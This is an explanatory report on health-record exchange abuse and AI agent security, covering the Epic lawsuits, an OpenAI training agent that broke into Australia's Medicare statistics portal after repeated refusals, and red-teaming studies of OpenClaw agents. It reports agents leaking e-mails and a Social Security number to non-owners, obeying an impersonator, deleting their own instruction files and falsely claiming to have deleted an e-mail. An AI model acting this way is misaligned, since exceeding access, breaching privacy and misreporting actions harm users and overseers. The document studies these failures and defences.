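So far, one defendant has admitted misuse. GuardDog Telehealth, a customer of Health Gorilla, agreed to a judgment that the parties filed on March 13. In it, GuardDog said that it had meant to provide care for chronic illnesses but that this "did not happen", and that its business had instead been to request and summarise medical records and give them to law firms. GuardDog also had to delete the records it had obtained, according to Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026). By April 2, Epic had announced that the court had entered the judgment and permanently barred GuardDog from both networks.

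Days after the filing, GuardDog's co-owner Justine Hanna said in a joint press release with Health Gorilla that the company's services had been for treatment, and that the patients had signed authorisations for the release of their records. Her claim about treatment is hard to reconcile with GuardDog's own admission and the judgment. The authorisations might have given GuardDog another lawful way to obtain the records, but a patient's permission to share records with a lawyer doesn't make the lawyer's work treatment.

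The admission is also weaker evidence against Health Gorilla than against GuardDog. GuardDog said it "understood and believed" that Health Gorilla knew about its work for law firms. Health Gorilla replied that GuardDog never claimed to have told it this, and that GuardDog had described its services as treatment in 21 recorded meetings. If Health Gorilla is right, it has a good defence against the charge that it knew. But its account would also mean that it did not learn GuardDog's actual business in 21 meetings, which is a poor result for a system that depends on implementers for vetting.

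Epic has dropped its claims against SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving over 100,000 records. Olsen (2026) reported in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that SelfRx's founder said the company had requested records for 21 patients and had given nobody permission to make requests in its name. The founder did not know who had taken the rest. If that is true, someone impersonated SelfRx, and other participants answered the requests because SelfRx was listed in the directory.

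| Company | Epic's accusation | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Gorilla | Connected customers despite clear signs that they were not treating patients | Denies it | No decision reported |
| RavillaMed | Took records without providing care | Asked for dismissal | No decision reported |
| Mammoth | Continued Integritort's business | Asked for dismissal | No decision reported |
| LlamaLab | Helped to take and profit from records | Says it has never sold patient data | No decision reported |
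| GuardDog | Gave records to law firms | Admitted it, then said its services were for treatment | Permanent ban |
| SelfRx | Retrieved over 100,000 records | Says it requested records for 21 patients | Epic dropped its claims |

No court has found at trial that any of these companies lied. Even GuardDog's entry in the table is based on an agreement between the parties.

The latest ruling concerns where to hear the cases. Patients had filed their own class actions, and on August 7, 2026, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, which groups similar federal lawsuits, assigned nine of them to Judge K. Michael Moore in southern Florida. The panel said it intended to send Epic's suit there too, although the parties could object. To explain why the cases belong together, the panel wrote that "Health Gorilla's conduct led to all the alleged breaches". It had not tried the facts, so this was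 not a finding of fault.

Epic, the plaintiff in this case, is a defendant in others that concern the same requests. Some of the patients are suing it and the hospitals that released the records, arguing that these organisations should have protected the records better.

### Proving who an agent acts for

None of these cases is about a home agent, so any lessons for home agents are inferences. The first question is what an agent should put in the purpose field.

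The woman's agent doesn't treat her, so it should not send a treatment request. Its developer might be tempted to have it send one anyway, because treatment requests normally get an answer and require no proof from the patient. A company that sold home agents and employed a few doctors for online consultations could persuade itself that everything it did was treatment. Even if the woman were happy for the company to have her records, the request would give her clinic a false reason, and the clinic couldn't tell it from a request by a company she had never heard of.

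TEFCA has a separate purpose for patients, called individual access services. It asks for evidence that the treatment route doesn't require:

1. The woman chooses an app whose company has joined TEFCA to provide individual access.
2. An approved identity company checks who she is, to a standard called Identity Assurance Level 2. She might photograph her driving licence and then take a picture of her face for comparison.
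3. The identity company issues a signed digital statement of the details it has verified, such as her name, date of birth and address.
4. The app sends a request marked as individual access, with the signed statement attached.
5. Her clinic's system checks the signature, matches the details to a patient and returns the records.

The clinic gets evidence of her identity from a specialist and doesn't have to take the app's word for it.

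The identity check confirms that the woman was present when she enrolled, perhaps months ago, but not that she wants her records today or that the agent is following her instructions rather than those in a hostile e-mail. A thief who takes over the app after the check may be able to use her verified identity. The clinic's software can also match her to the wrong patient, especially if two people share a name and date of birth.

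Her daughter can easily pass the identity check, but it would prove only that she is the daughter. To get her mother's records, she needs legal authority, such as a suitable power of attorney, and somebody has to read the document and check that it is still in force. If she uses an agent, the clinic would also need to know that the software acts for her and that she acts for her mother. A signed mandate could state all of this in a form that software can check, with an end date and a list of permitted data. Without such a mandate, families will probably keep sharing passwords.

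The identity check can also exclude honest people. An 81-year-old who has stopped driving may have no valid licence, and the face comparison may fail if her passport photograph is nine years old. She needs an alternative, such as an in-person check at her clinic. If the alternative requires only a phone call and her date of birth, impostors will use it to avoid the stricter check.

Home agents would also make abuse harder to spot. Epic treats a large number of requests with little data sent back as a warning sign. If a million households had agents that checked for new records once a day, those agents would make 365 million requests a year and send back almost nothing. Their traffic would look more suspicious than RavillaMed's, even though every request could be legitimate. The networks can monitor requests for individual access separately from requests for treatment, but this works only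 if developers label them correctly.

### False entries in the record

An agent also has to read what other people have added to the record. Real providers normally send records as well as request them, so a company that only took records would stand out. This gave it a reason to send the alleged junk documents. According to the HIPAA Journal, Epic claims that some of these documents had no clinical value and served as "clinical camouflage", and that others repeated earlier diagnoses of the kind that often feature in lawsuits.

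Repeating a diagnosis that is already in the record can still mislead an agent. Suppose the woman's clinic wrongly records that she has kidney disease, and a sham provider copies this into its own document. Her agent finds two organisations that agree, and might treat the diagnosis as well established. If the clinic later corrects its mistake, the copy doesn't change, so the agent finds kidney disease listed by the sham provider but not by the clinic. In both cases the sham provider's document adds no evidence, because its author never examined her.

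A doctor who opens the document may notice that it contains no examination, test or plan. Software that merges records from many sources may keep only the diagnosis and a date, which hides those suspicious gaps. The false entry could then reach the short list that the agent gives an ambulance crew.

Someone could also plant a prompt injection in such a document. The alleged junk seems to have been meant to imitate care, and there are no reports that it contained hidden instructions or misled an AI agent. But if the allegations are true, people with no role in a patient's care have already put text into the patient's record. An attacker could do the same without access to the woman's e-mail or calendar.

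The agent should therefore keep the name of the organisation that wrote each entry, and show it whenever the entry matters. It could ask the woman about any provider she hasn't mentioned before. It shouldn't delete an entry on its own, because an unfamiliar name is often innocent, such as a laboratory that her clinic uses. It should leave the entry off the emergency list until her doctor has confirmed it, unless the entry warns of a severe allergy. The agent should pass on such a warning marked as unconfirmed, because a wrong one can deprive her of a useful drug but a missing one can kill her.

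Correcting the record can be difficult. HIPAA gives patients the right to ask a provider to amend its records, and the provider normally has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if another organisation created the entry, unless the patient has good reason to believe that the organisation is no longer available to make the change. A closed shell company would seem to meet that condition, but the woman would have to find out that it had closed and argue that the exception applies, though her agent could draft the letter.

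### Stricter checks and their cost

Implementers could vet new customers more thoroughly before connecting them by confirming medical licences, checking whether their owners were also behind companies that a network has banned, and asking for evidence that they have real patients. Checking the owners would address the alleged move from Integritort to Mammoth. These checks would burden small practices and new services most, because they have fewer staff to deal with forms and would have to treat patients without outside records while they waited.

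A temporary limit, such as 100 records a day for each new customer until it passes an audit, would be less of a burden. Under that limit, a company that wanted 17,000 records in August could have taken at most 3,100. Most small clinics would never reach the limit, and the network could exempt emergency departments. The limit would not apply to an established company that changed its business, or to someone who used an established company's name.

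Audits could catch some of those. An auditor could pick 50 of a company's requests at random and ask for proof that it had treated each patient. If 10% of its requests were false, the chance of picking at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^50 ≈ 0.995

If only one request in 1,000 was false, the chance would fall to about 5%. Random audits are therefore good at finding companies that take records in bulk, but they would usually miss a clinic employee who looks up a former partner. The auditor also has to contact some of the patients, because a company that invents medical documents can invent them for an auditor too.

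Patients could help catch the rare cases if they were told about requests for their records, but today the woman may never find out. HIPAA entitles her to a list of certain disclosures of her records, but the list doesn't have to include those made for treatment, and her clinic would have logged a false treatment request as treatment. A notice that named the requester and the date would let her object. Because it would arrive after her record had been sent, it would protect other patients more than it protected her.

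Many notices would also confuse patients, who may not recognize the legal name of a hospital's laboratory. A home agent could compare each request with a patient's appointments and tell her only about the requests it couldn't explain. It would need very little access, because it could compare them using the requester's name and the date, without the medical record.

All of these checks leave open who may refuse a request. If Epic can block a company it suspects, it can also block a competitor, and a refusal can leave a doctor without a patient's history. Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* shows regulators pushing for both tighter control and more sharing in 2026, with new federal oversight of TEFCA and a warning that software developers could lose their certification for blocking information. Experts who spoke to MedCity News (2026) saw the lawsuit more as a sign that the industry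 needs standard rules for exchange than as an attempt to stop one bad actor.

It would make sense for the networks, rather than a competitor of the company under suspicion, to decide on suspensions, under published rules and with a quick appeal. Treatment requests from established hospitals should still get an immediate answer, because doctors need to know before they operate whether an unconscious patient is taking a blood thinner. Most of the checks on a suspicious requester can take place the next day.

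## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files at an Australian government agency. OpenAI's researchers had only asked it to look into public spending on medicines, and nobody had told it to break in.

The agency, Services Australia, runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The agent got into its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

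### From the break-in to the announcement

*Press conference* (2026), an official transcript from the Prime Minister of Australia, dates the research task to June 18. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives July 18, which appears to be a mistake. The agent got into the portal early on June 19, Australian time.

The table uses Australian time. Most of it comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which summarises e-mails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

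| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the Medicare portal |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails a Services Australia mailbox for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the e-mail in a daily check |
| September 15 | They confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which handles national cyber security |
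| September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The sequence took 97 days. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for up to 54 of those days, and then took at least 29 days to send the e-mail. The public found out 14 days after that.

After a group of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the break-in. The size of the search helps explain why OpenAI knew nothing in June or July, but not why it took four weeks to tell Services Australia after documenting the break-in.

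### What the agent reached

According to OpenAI's e-mail, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or given itself a way to return.

Australian officials agreed that no personal data seemed to be involved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the files held "aggregated medical statistics", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Statistics can sometimes identify people, for example if only one patient in a small town takes a rare drug. That was probably not a problem here, since Marles also said that the information wasn't particularly sensitive and that the government had since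 made it public.

Marles overstated the case by saying that the system had not been compromised "in any way", because the agent had read internal files and written one. Albanese was more careful, saying there was no evidence of a broader compromise of Services Australia's network and that the investigation was continuing.

The number of other organisations the agents affected is less clear. Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural. The headline of Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) describes three other government systems as "potentially compromised". None of this confirms that an agent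 reached files at a second health body.

### A break-in without an attacker

The portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and the agent tried other approaches until one worked. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". Marles compared the files to something behind a fence that wasn't very high, and said the agent climbed it without being asked.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour misaligned, meaning that the model's developers didn't intend it. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the incident happened during training. The model was for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products.

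The agent was still working on the task its owners had given it, and nobody has reported that it used a false identity or followed a hostile instruction. Two defences against deliberate deception would therefore not have stopped it. A phone company can counter spoofing by checking whether a caller may use a number, and a developer can counter prompt injection by keeping the text of e-mails away from the model that takes actions.

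A home agent could exceed its authority in a similar way without any hacking. Suppose the 81-year-old woman asks her agent to get her an earlier heart scan, and the clinic's portal offers nothing before March. The agent should tell her so. An agent that tried to get around that answer might mark her request as urgent, or phone the front desk and say her chest pain had got worse. She might then get her scan in January while a sicker patient waits. This example is an inference, and there is no report of a home agent doing this.

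Developers can't solve the problem by making agents give up easily, because persistence is often useful. The agent should ring again if the clinic's line is busy, but stop if the portal shows that the woman needs a referral. But many error messages don't make clear whether something has broken or the website has refused the request.

A sensible rule would let the agent repeat a permitted request but require it to ask her before trying a different method. Her approval would not always be enough, since she can't authorize it to open the clinic's internal files. A list of allowed websites would not solve this either, because it would have to include the clinic's portal.

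It is hard to say how likely a commercial agent is to behave like this. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, so break-ins may be extremely rare per task. But in most of those runs, the agent probably never encountered a website that refused it access. A clinic would need to know how often an agent breaks in after being refused, which can't be worked out from the total number of runs. The missing safeguards also make the Medicare case a poor guide to OpenAI's public products, though it does show that a model can behave this way on an ordinary research task.

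### What a provider can tell from the traffic

A public website receives little information about its visitors beyond their network addresses, the pages they request, the timing, and a label that their software supplies and can easily fake. An address in a data centre suggests that the visitor is software, but it doesn't show who set the task or why. A university program that downloads drug statistics every month could look much the same as the agent did at first.

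A clinic knows more when an agent signs in to its patient portal, because the requests come from a particular patient's account. It still can't tell whether the patient knows what her agent is doing. If the agent started probing the portal, the clinic might conclude that she, or someone who had stolen her login, was attacking it, and lock her out of her records.

A visitor's behaviour is better evidence than its address. One refused request means little, since people often follow old links, but dozens in different forms within a few minutes are a good reason to block the visitor, whether it is a criminal or somebody's AI assistant. The block has to be automatic, because few clinics have anyone watching their website overnight. A clinic should also give blocked visitors a phone number, in case it has blocked a patient by mistake.

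This wouldn't catch an agent that spread its attempts over several weeks. The server must still check whether each visitor may have each file.

Cyber Daily reported in August on an appeal for AI companies to make their agents' identities traceable and accountable. Agents could carry a signed label, similar to a signed phone number. From the label, a clinic could learn which company ran the agent and whom to contact, but not whether the agent was behaving properly. With such a label, Services Australia could have phoned OpenAI in June if someone had noticed the agent.

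Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), considered the slow detection on both sides the main lesson of the incident. Sharma argued that if OpenAI couldn't see what its own agent was doing at the time, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they monitor their agents at runtime.

The company that runs an agent is in the best position to notice unauthorised behaviour. It can see the task, the refusals and what the agent tries next, while the website's operator sees only a series of requests. In July, ASD (2026) advised organisations that use agents to consider live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour, logs, and a way to stop an agent. The developer would have to do this for a home agent, because the woman can't watch it all day.

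Providers still have to prepare for agents that nobody stops. After the incident, Australia ordered government departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported. In separate guidance on attacks that use AI, ASD advises boards to accept short outages of online services so that staff can fix weaknesses faster. Services Australia closed the statistics portal altogether and moved the data to more secure systems. A clinic would find it harder to close a portal that patients use for prescriptions and test results, and would need enough people to answer the phones while it was down.

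### Who should hear about it, and how fast

Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's decision to report the break-in by e-mailing a public mailbox. The e-mail is easier to defend than the delay. Services Australia had set up the mailbox to receive security tips from outsiders, and OpenAI's message described what the model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence.

A report of a website weakness can usually wait for the next daily check, but OpenAI's message also disclosed that its own software had already used the weakness, read internal files and left a file behind. That information should have gone straight to a person who could act on it. OpenAI could have phoned the agency or contacted ASD in August.

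Services Australia also lost time, as its staff found the e-mail almost 36 hours after it arrived and began checking the claim the following Monday. When a journalist in New York asked Albanese how long the government had taken to get the e-mail out of the mailbox, he replied with the date of the report to ASD, September 15. The tabled documents later showed the delay of almost 36 hours.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also finds that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond the portal.

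National auditors had already rated Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective" in 2024, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The audit covered the agency's general preparations, so it doesn't show that this portal was badly protected.

If a home agent broke into a clinic's system, the agent's developer should tell the clinic, by phone if possible. A day seems a reasonable limit for the first notice, because it needs to include only which system the agent entered, when, and whom the clinic can call. The developer should tell the national cyber security agency at the same time, because many small clinics have no security staff and a receptionist may be the one reading their public mailbox.

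The developer should also tell the agent's owner, who may otherwise keep using it. Explaining the incident to the clinic creates a privacy problem that the Australian case didn't have, because the developer might have to reveal what the woman had asked her agent to do, which could include something she hadn't told her doctor. The first notice could leave out her name and her request. But if the agent had changed a medical record, the clinic would need to know immediately whose record it was.

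### Existing duties and the government's plans

Australia's existing notification laws fit the incident badly. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must tell the privacy regulator and the people affected when a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. This incident apparently involved no personal information, and even if it had, the duty would have fallen mainly on Services Australia, which didn't know about the break-in. Operators of critical hospitals must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them, but that duty also falls on the hospital rather than the company whose agent got in.

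The law firm Sparke Helmore suggests that a person affected by a data breach involving autonomous AI could consider suing the provider for serious invasion of privacy, and that more serious cases could go to the police. It also recommends that organisations rely on strong contracts until the law is updated. A contract can help a clinic deal with its own software supplier, but not with an agent that comes from a company with which the clinic has no agreement, as happened to Services Australia.

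On November 10, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. The proposals set neither a reporting rule nor a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), so an AI company that discovered a similar break-in today would have no new Australian reporting duty or deadline to meet. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

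Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports another option, an offence of "failure to prevent". Many crimes depend on intent, which is a problem when an agent breaks in and its developer says it never meant that to happen. This offence could instead depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to stop its agent. A court would probably ask whether the company monitored the agent and had a way to halt it.

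Heavy penalties could discourage companies from looking for such incidents or admitting to them. The government learned about this one only because OpenAI searched its old records and sent the e-mail. A company that expected prosecution might have its lawyers read the records first. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October to face a parliamentary inquiry and described new measures to prevent a repeat.

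Leaving disclosure to the companies is not a good alternative, though. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

The best compromise is probably to punish late reporting more heavily than an accident reported at once. A short reporting deadline would have made little difference to the statistics portal, where the agent seems to have done no lasting harm. It would matter much more if an agent had changed a patient's allergy list, because doctors could rely on the false entry until someone told the clinic.

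## Securing nine agents at a healthcare company

In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six AI agents misbehave. One researcher got an agent to give them a list of 124 e-mails, partly by telling it that time was running out. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this and other failures in eleven case studies. A month later, a security executive published a design for protecting nine agents at a healthcare technology company from the same attacks.

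### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

The six agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to chat, e-mail, files and a command line. Each had an owner, an e-mail account, its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server) and access to the chat service Discord. They could run almost any command and rewrite their own instructions. Four used the language model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

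Several people could write to each agent, but only one of them owned it, as would be the case with a home agent. The researcher who obtained the 124 e-mail records did not own Ash, the agent that sent them. He accused Ash of breaching his privacy, said the matter was urgent and asked for a table of all e-mails since the day before. Ash sent him the senders and subjects, and later the full text of nine e-mails that had nothing to do with him.

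Another agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a Social Security number from an e-mail. When the researcher then asked for the whole e-mail, Jarvis sent it, including the number, bank details and medical information. The 81-year-old woman's agent could make the same mistake if it refused to name her diagnosis but then forwarded the clinic's letter.

A researcher changed his Discord display name to impersonate Ash's owner. Ash caught this in the channel where it had already refused his requests, because his permanent user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. The impostor then got Ash to delete its memory and instruction files and give him administrative access.

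Ash also told a researcher that it had deleted a secret e-mail when it had only reset its own mail program. The e-mail was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. If a home agent wrongly reported deleting a medical letter, the woman would think the letter was gone.

The agents resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. Two others dismissed an e-mail claiming that a thief had taken over their owner's accounts, but they checked by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the thief would have controlled if the story had been true.

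Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often. They didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. They ran the eleventh case, in which Ash spread a false accusation by e-mail, after the two weeks ended. Ash and Jarvis, which produced most of the worst failures, both used Kimi K2.5, and stronger models have come out since. The cases are good tests for a home agent, but they don't show how likely it is to fail.

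### Twelve keys in one agent's settings

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies these cases to a company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. The company's nine agents also ran on OpenClaw, with Claude as the model. They seem to have been internal tools for jobs such as software development, not tools for patients, but a leak could still have exposed patients' data.

On March 11, 2026, a separate auditing agent called Tony checked the nine machines and found four serious problems on three of them. One machine's start-up settings contained 12 API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access other services. Any program on that machine could also read the main configuration file, which held the agent's credentials. A second machine had the same problem with its configuration file, and a third had a key for the AI model in its start-up settings.

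The company fixed all four problems that day by removing the keys from the settings and restricting who could read the files. Four less serious findings, about credential files scattered through work folders, remained open. The other six machines had only minor problems or none.

Maiti doesn't say whether the company replaced the exposed keys. Removing a key from a file doesn't stop someone who has already copied it from using it, and the clean-up also saved backups of the old settings, which presumably contain the keys. If the woman found her portal password in her agent's notes, she should change the password as well as delete the note.

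The company had already introduced tighter file permissions on February 16. Either these had not reached every machine by March or later changes had undone them, so it makes sense to repeat such audits regularly.

### What each layer stops

The first layer of Maiti's design isolates each agent in a container, a closed-off workspace on a shared computer. Google's gVisor software intercepts every request the agent makes to the operating system. An attacker who takes over an agent can damage its workspace but should not be able to read other agents' files. This isolation adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which nobody would notice when the model takes at least half a second to answer.

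Isolation doesn't restrict the agent's ordinary tasks, however. A hijacked home agent could cancel the woman's heart scan from inside a perfect sandbox, because managing appointments is one of those tasks.

The second layer is a credential proxy, a small program that holds the keys so that the agent doesn't have to:

1. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key.
2. The proxy checks the destination, the size of the request and how many requests the agent has made.
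3. It adds the key and forwards the request.
4. It returns the answer to the agent.

A proxy would have prevented all four serious findings, because the agent can't leak a key it never receives. But an attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy. If the proxy held the access token for the woman's clinic, a hostile e-mail couldn't make the agent reveal the token, but it might make the agent fetch her records. So the proxy should also check what each request is for, and could allow the agent to fetch her medicine list but not her doctors' notes.

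The third layer is a list of permitted destinations for each agent. The company's operations agents, for example, may contact only Anthropic, Slack and Telegram. The network blocks and logs everything else, so a hijacked agent can't send patients' data to an unknown website.

The destination list is much weaker when it includes a messaging service, because it controls which service the agent uses but not whom the agent writes to. Jarvis revealed the Social Security number over Discord, and any list for an agent that worked there would have included Discord. Maiti counts the list as a defence in that case, which seems too generous. Maiti also says that the list would have stopped Ash's false accusation by blocking e-mail, but the woman's agent needs e-mail to write to her clinic. The list also doesn't control what an agent does on a permitted website, which was the problem with the Medicare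 portal.

The fourth layer marks which text the model should trust. OpenClaw's software puts each incoming message in an envelope that states the sender's identity, the channel and the time. Under its instructions, the model should identify the sender only from this envelope. Names, quoted messages and search results carry an "untrusted" label. The agent also has five written rules, including one against treating quoted text as a command.

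The attacker can't edit the envelope, so it should protect against the changed display name. It won't help if someone steals the daughter's account, because the message then comes from her real account. Maiti acknowledges that this layer is the most brittle because it depends on the model following the instructions.

The written rules are also kept in a file that OpenClaw agents can normally edit. The impostor in the earlier study had Ash delete such files, and Maiti doesn't mention locking them. Making the file read-only would be an easy improvement. It would be even better if ordinary software checked the sender's ID before the agent could carry out a sensitive command, because fooling the model would then not be enough.

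### How much of the design was in use

In the abstract, Maiti says the company developed and deployed this architecture, and reports results from 90 days. Later in the paper, Maiti calls the version with isolation, the proxy and destination lists the "current migration target". By March 9, the company's standard machine had a firewall, connection logs, a web address filter and the written rules. Of the four layers, only the written rules were clearly in use on all nine agents.

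The dates don't add up to 90 days either. The earliest date Maiti gives is February 3, for the original machine with no hardening, and the audit took place 36 days later. Ninety days from February 3 would end in May, but the paper is from March. The agents may have been running before February 3.

Maiti also claims in the abstract that the design covers all eleven attack patterns, but in the body counts nine that it addresses directly, one that it addresses partly and one outside its scope. In the partly addressed case, a researcher used guilt to extract ever larger concessions from Ash, and in the excluded one, a model provider cut off answers on political topics. The nine seem to include a case in which two agents helped each other download a research paper, which Maiti marks as needing no defence. That leaves eight attacks. The brittle fourth layer is the only defence against two of them,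 the impersonation and a rulebook that an outsider could secretly edit.

Maiti did not publish attack success rates from before or after the changes. The paper says that labelling untrusted text reduced obedience to injected instructions "in our testing", but gives no figures. To find out whether the design works, the company could run each of the eight attacks many times against both the old and the new agents. Even 20 failed attempts in a row would be weak evidence of safety, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

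1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

It would take about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

Maiti is vice-president of trust at Commure and runs another company, nFactor Technologies, so a success story would be good for business. Still, Maiti published embarrassing audit results and announced an open-source release of the configurations, which would let others test them. The design is sensible, and the audit is decent evidence that companies leave keys unsecured. But the paper provides almost no evidence of how much the full design reduces successful attacks.

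Tony, the auditing agent, is itself a risk because it can log in to all nine machines. The company keeps a record of Tony's actions that Tony can't change, which would help after an attack but might not prevent one. An ordinary program could have found the four serious problems by searching files for keys and checking permissions, and a hostile message could not have changed what it did. Maiti suggests such scanners for future work.

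### Treating the model as an untrusted user

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), researchers in Germany, have tested some of these defences. A shared computer's operating system checks whether each user may open a file, rather than relying on users to leave each other's files alone. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, they argue that an agent's software should likewise treat the language model as an untrusted user and enforce the limits itself, even if an attacker has fooled the model.

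The tests covered 16 attacks on OpenClaw and three similar agents, mostly with the recommended settings. Each attack was tried up to three times and counted as successful if it worked at least once.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a protective wrapper | 11 | 5 | 0 |
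| IronClaw | Designed for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very small program | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Isolation and separate credential storage helped, since an attempt to steal a stored secret worked only against OpenClaw. NemoClaw, with the most complete network filter, was the only agent that refused to open an arbitrary web address. Yet all four agents, including NemoClaw, sent messages to a stranger at the attacker's request. This supports the concern that a list of permitted destinations won't stop leaks through a messaging service on that list.

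All four also revealed one user's secret to another. This could easily happen in a family. Suppose the woman tells her agent that she has fallen twice this month and doesn't want to worry her daughter. If the agent keeps one memory for everyone, it might mention the falls when her daughter asks how she has been. Instructing the model to be discreet is not enough, so the agent's software should keep a separate memory for each person and share only what that person has agreed to.

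Add-ons are another risk. Pirch and colleagues cite a report of hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw in February 2026. In their tests, one add-on could read a secret that another had saved, except on IronClaw, where the attack did not apply. A free blood pressure tracker could in principle copy the woman's medicine list this way.

The main tests used the open model Qwen3.5, and the researchers concluded that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. Their results for OpenClaw were more encouraging, since only 5 of the 16 attacks worked with GPT-5.5. However, they did not adapt the attacks to the newer model, which a determined attacker would do. On IronClaw, GPT-5.5 stopped only one of the seven attacks that had worked with Qwen. A better model helps, but the software around it still needs to limit what the agent can do.

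### What a household product could enforce

The developer of a home agent could provide many of these protections alone, but others depend on the organisations the agent contacts. The table applies the two papers' ideas to the woman's agent.

| Protection | What the developer can do alone | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Run each household's agent in its own sandbox | Nothing |
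| Credential proxy | Keep passwords and tokens away from the model | The clinic must offer a login with fewer powers than the patient's |
| Destination list | Limit whom the agent can write to or call | The clinic must publish its addresses and announce changes |
| Sender checks | Recognise the registered accounts of the daughter and carers | The clinic must sign its messages |
| Separate memories | Keep each person's conversations apart | Nothing |
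| Activity log | Store it where the agent can't change it | The clinic must record which requests came from an agent |

These protections are easier to provide for an agent in the developer's cloud than for one on the woman's laptop. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often let local agents run under the same user account they use themselves. The agent can then act as the user and reach nearly everything the user can. NIST recommends running local agents in a sandbox too, but an 81-year-old is unlikely to set one up, so the product would have to do it for her.

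The portal password shows why the clinic has to cooperate. A proxy can hide the password from the model, but once the agent has signed in, it can do everything the woman can. The developer could program the proxy to block the button that changes her pharmacy, which might work until the clinic redesigned its website. A separate login that can't change the pharmacy is much more dependable, and only the clinic can create one.

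Dispatch centres would also need to take part, since they or the phone companies would have to support some way of verifying that a caller is an agent.

### Why a fixed list fails in an emergency

A company's software agents use much the same services every day, so a fixed list of destinations suits them. In an emergency, the woman's agent may need to contact people it has never dealt with. If she collapses at her daughter's flat, a different dispatch centre may be responsible. The ambulance may take her to a hospital she has never visited, and a paramedic may ring from an unknown mobile number to ask what medication she takes.

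A list she approved in January could block some of these contacts. The developer could let the agent add contacts to the list whenever it detects an emergency, but then an attacker could fake an emergency to get an address added.

A better rule would give the agent more freedom to call for help without letting it send more data. It could always dial the emergency number and let the phone network route the call to the right centre, if its phone service supports this. It should send only the facts she has already approved for the dispatcher and crew, because the new hospital can request her records through the exchange networks. If an unknown caller claims to be a paramedic, the agent could ask the dispatch centre to confirm this before reading out her medicines.

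The developer also has to decide what happens when the safeguards fail. Maiti notes that large internet services often change their network addresses, so an outdated list can block a permitted destination. The woman may need an ambulance before an engineer can correct the list. If the destination list or the proxy stops working, the agent should still be able to make an emergency voice call, but the software should block all transfers of records until someone fixes the problem.

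### Identity standards for agents

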